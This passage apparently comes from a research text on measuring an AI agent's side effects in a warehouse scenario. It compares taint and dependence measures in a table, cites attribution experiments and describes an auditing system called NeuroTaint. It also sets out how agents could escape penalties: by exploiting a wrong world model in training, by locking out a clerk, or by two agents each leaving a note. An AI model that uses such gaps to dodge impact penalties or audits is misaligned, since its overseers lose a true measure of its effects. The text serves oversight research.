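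| What the agent does | Narrow taint (stops at the clerk) | Wide taint (passes through the clerk) | Dependence | Higher of narrow taint and dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders directly | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leaves a note | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sends a report before three routine orders | 1 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Locks the clerk out, then sends the report | 2 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Stops the program that is holding back ten orders | 1 | 1 | 41 | 41 |
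| Places an order that another agent is also placing | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Leaves a note when another agent has left one too | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Withholds a warning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the combined measure, dependence handles most cases. It penalizes the agent for the note, the lockout and the stopped program, but not for the clerk's routine orders. Narrow taint covers the case where two agents place the same order and the purchasing system merges them. The order would still have gone out if only one agent had placed it, so it depends on neither one alone, but both leave a recorded trail.

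Experiments on language models show the same weakness in tests that remove one possible cause at a time. Xu and colleagues put a value in a prompt along with an unrelated passage, then measured how often a removal test ranked the value as more influential than the passage. With one copy of the value, the test succeeded 92.9% to 96.6% of the time, depending on the model. With two extra copies, removing one left the others in place, and the test succeeded only 54.0% to 68.8% of the time, where 50% is chance. Sightline, which follows attention, stayed between 99.0% and 100.0%.

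Narrow taint also sets a minimum penalty when the estimate of dependence is wrong. Suppose the model of the warehouse wrongly predicts that the clerk would have placed the agent's order anyway. A penalty on dependence alone would fall to zero, and the agent would learn in training to look for more orders that the model gets wrong. The combined measure would still penalize the agent for four variables.

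NeuroTaint, the auditing system built by Cai and colleagues, already combines the two kinds of evidence by checking for copied content before it tests for dependence. It also builds a graph of where data came from and keeps it between sessions, so a saved note stays linked to its source in later sessions. Across all the test scenarios, its F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed influences, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

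NeuroTaint tests for dependence only when its graph already connects a source to the action. In the warehouse, the graph would stop at the clerk, so NeuroTaint would never test whether the clerk's order depended on the note. For an impact penalty, the designer should instead calculate taint and dependence separately and use the higher number.

Even then, two agents that each leave a note escape the penalty for the order, because narrow taint stops at the clerk and the order doesn't depend on either note alone. Wide taint would penalize both agents for the order, but also for the clerk's routine work. The designer could instead estimate what would happen if both notes were missing. That is manageable with two agents, but with ten there are 1,023 possible groups to test.
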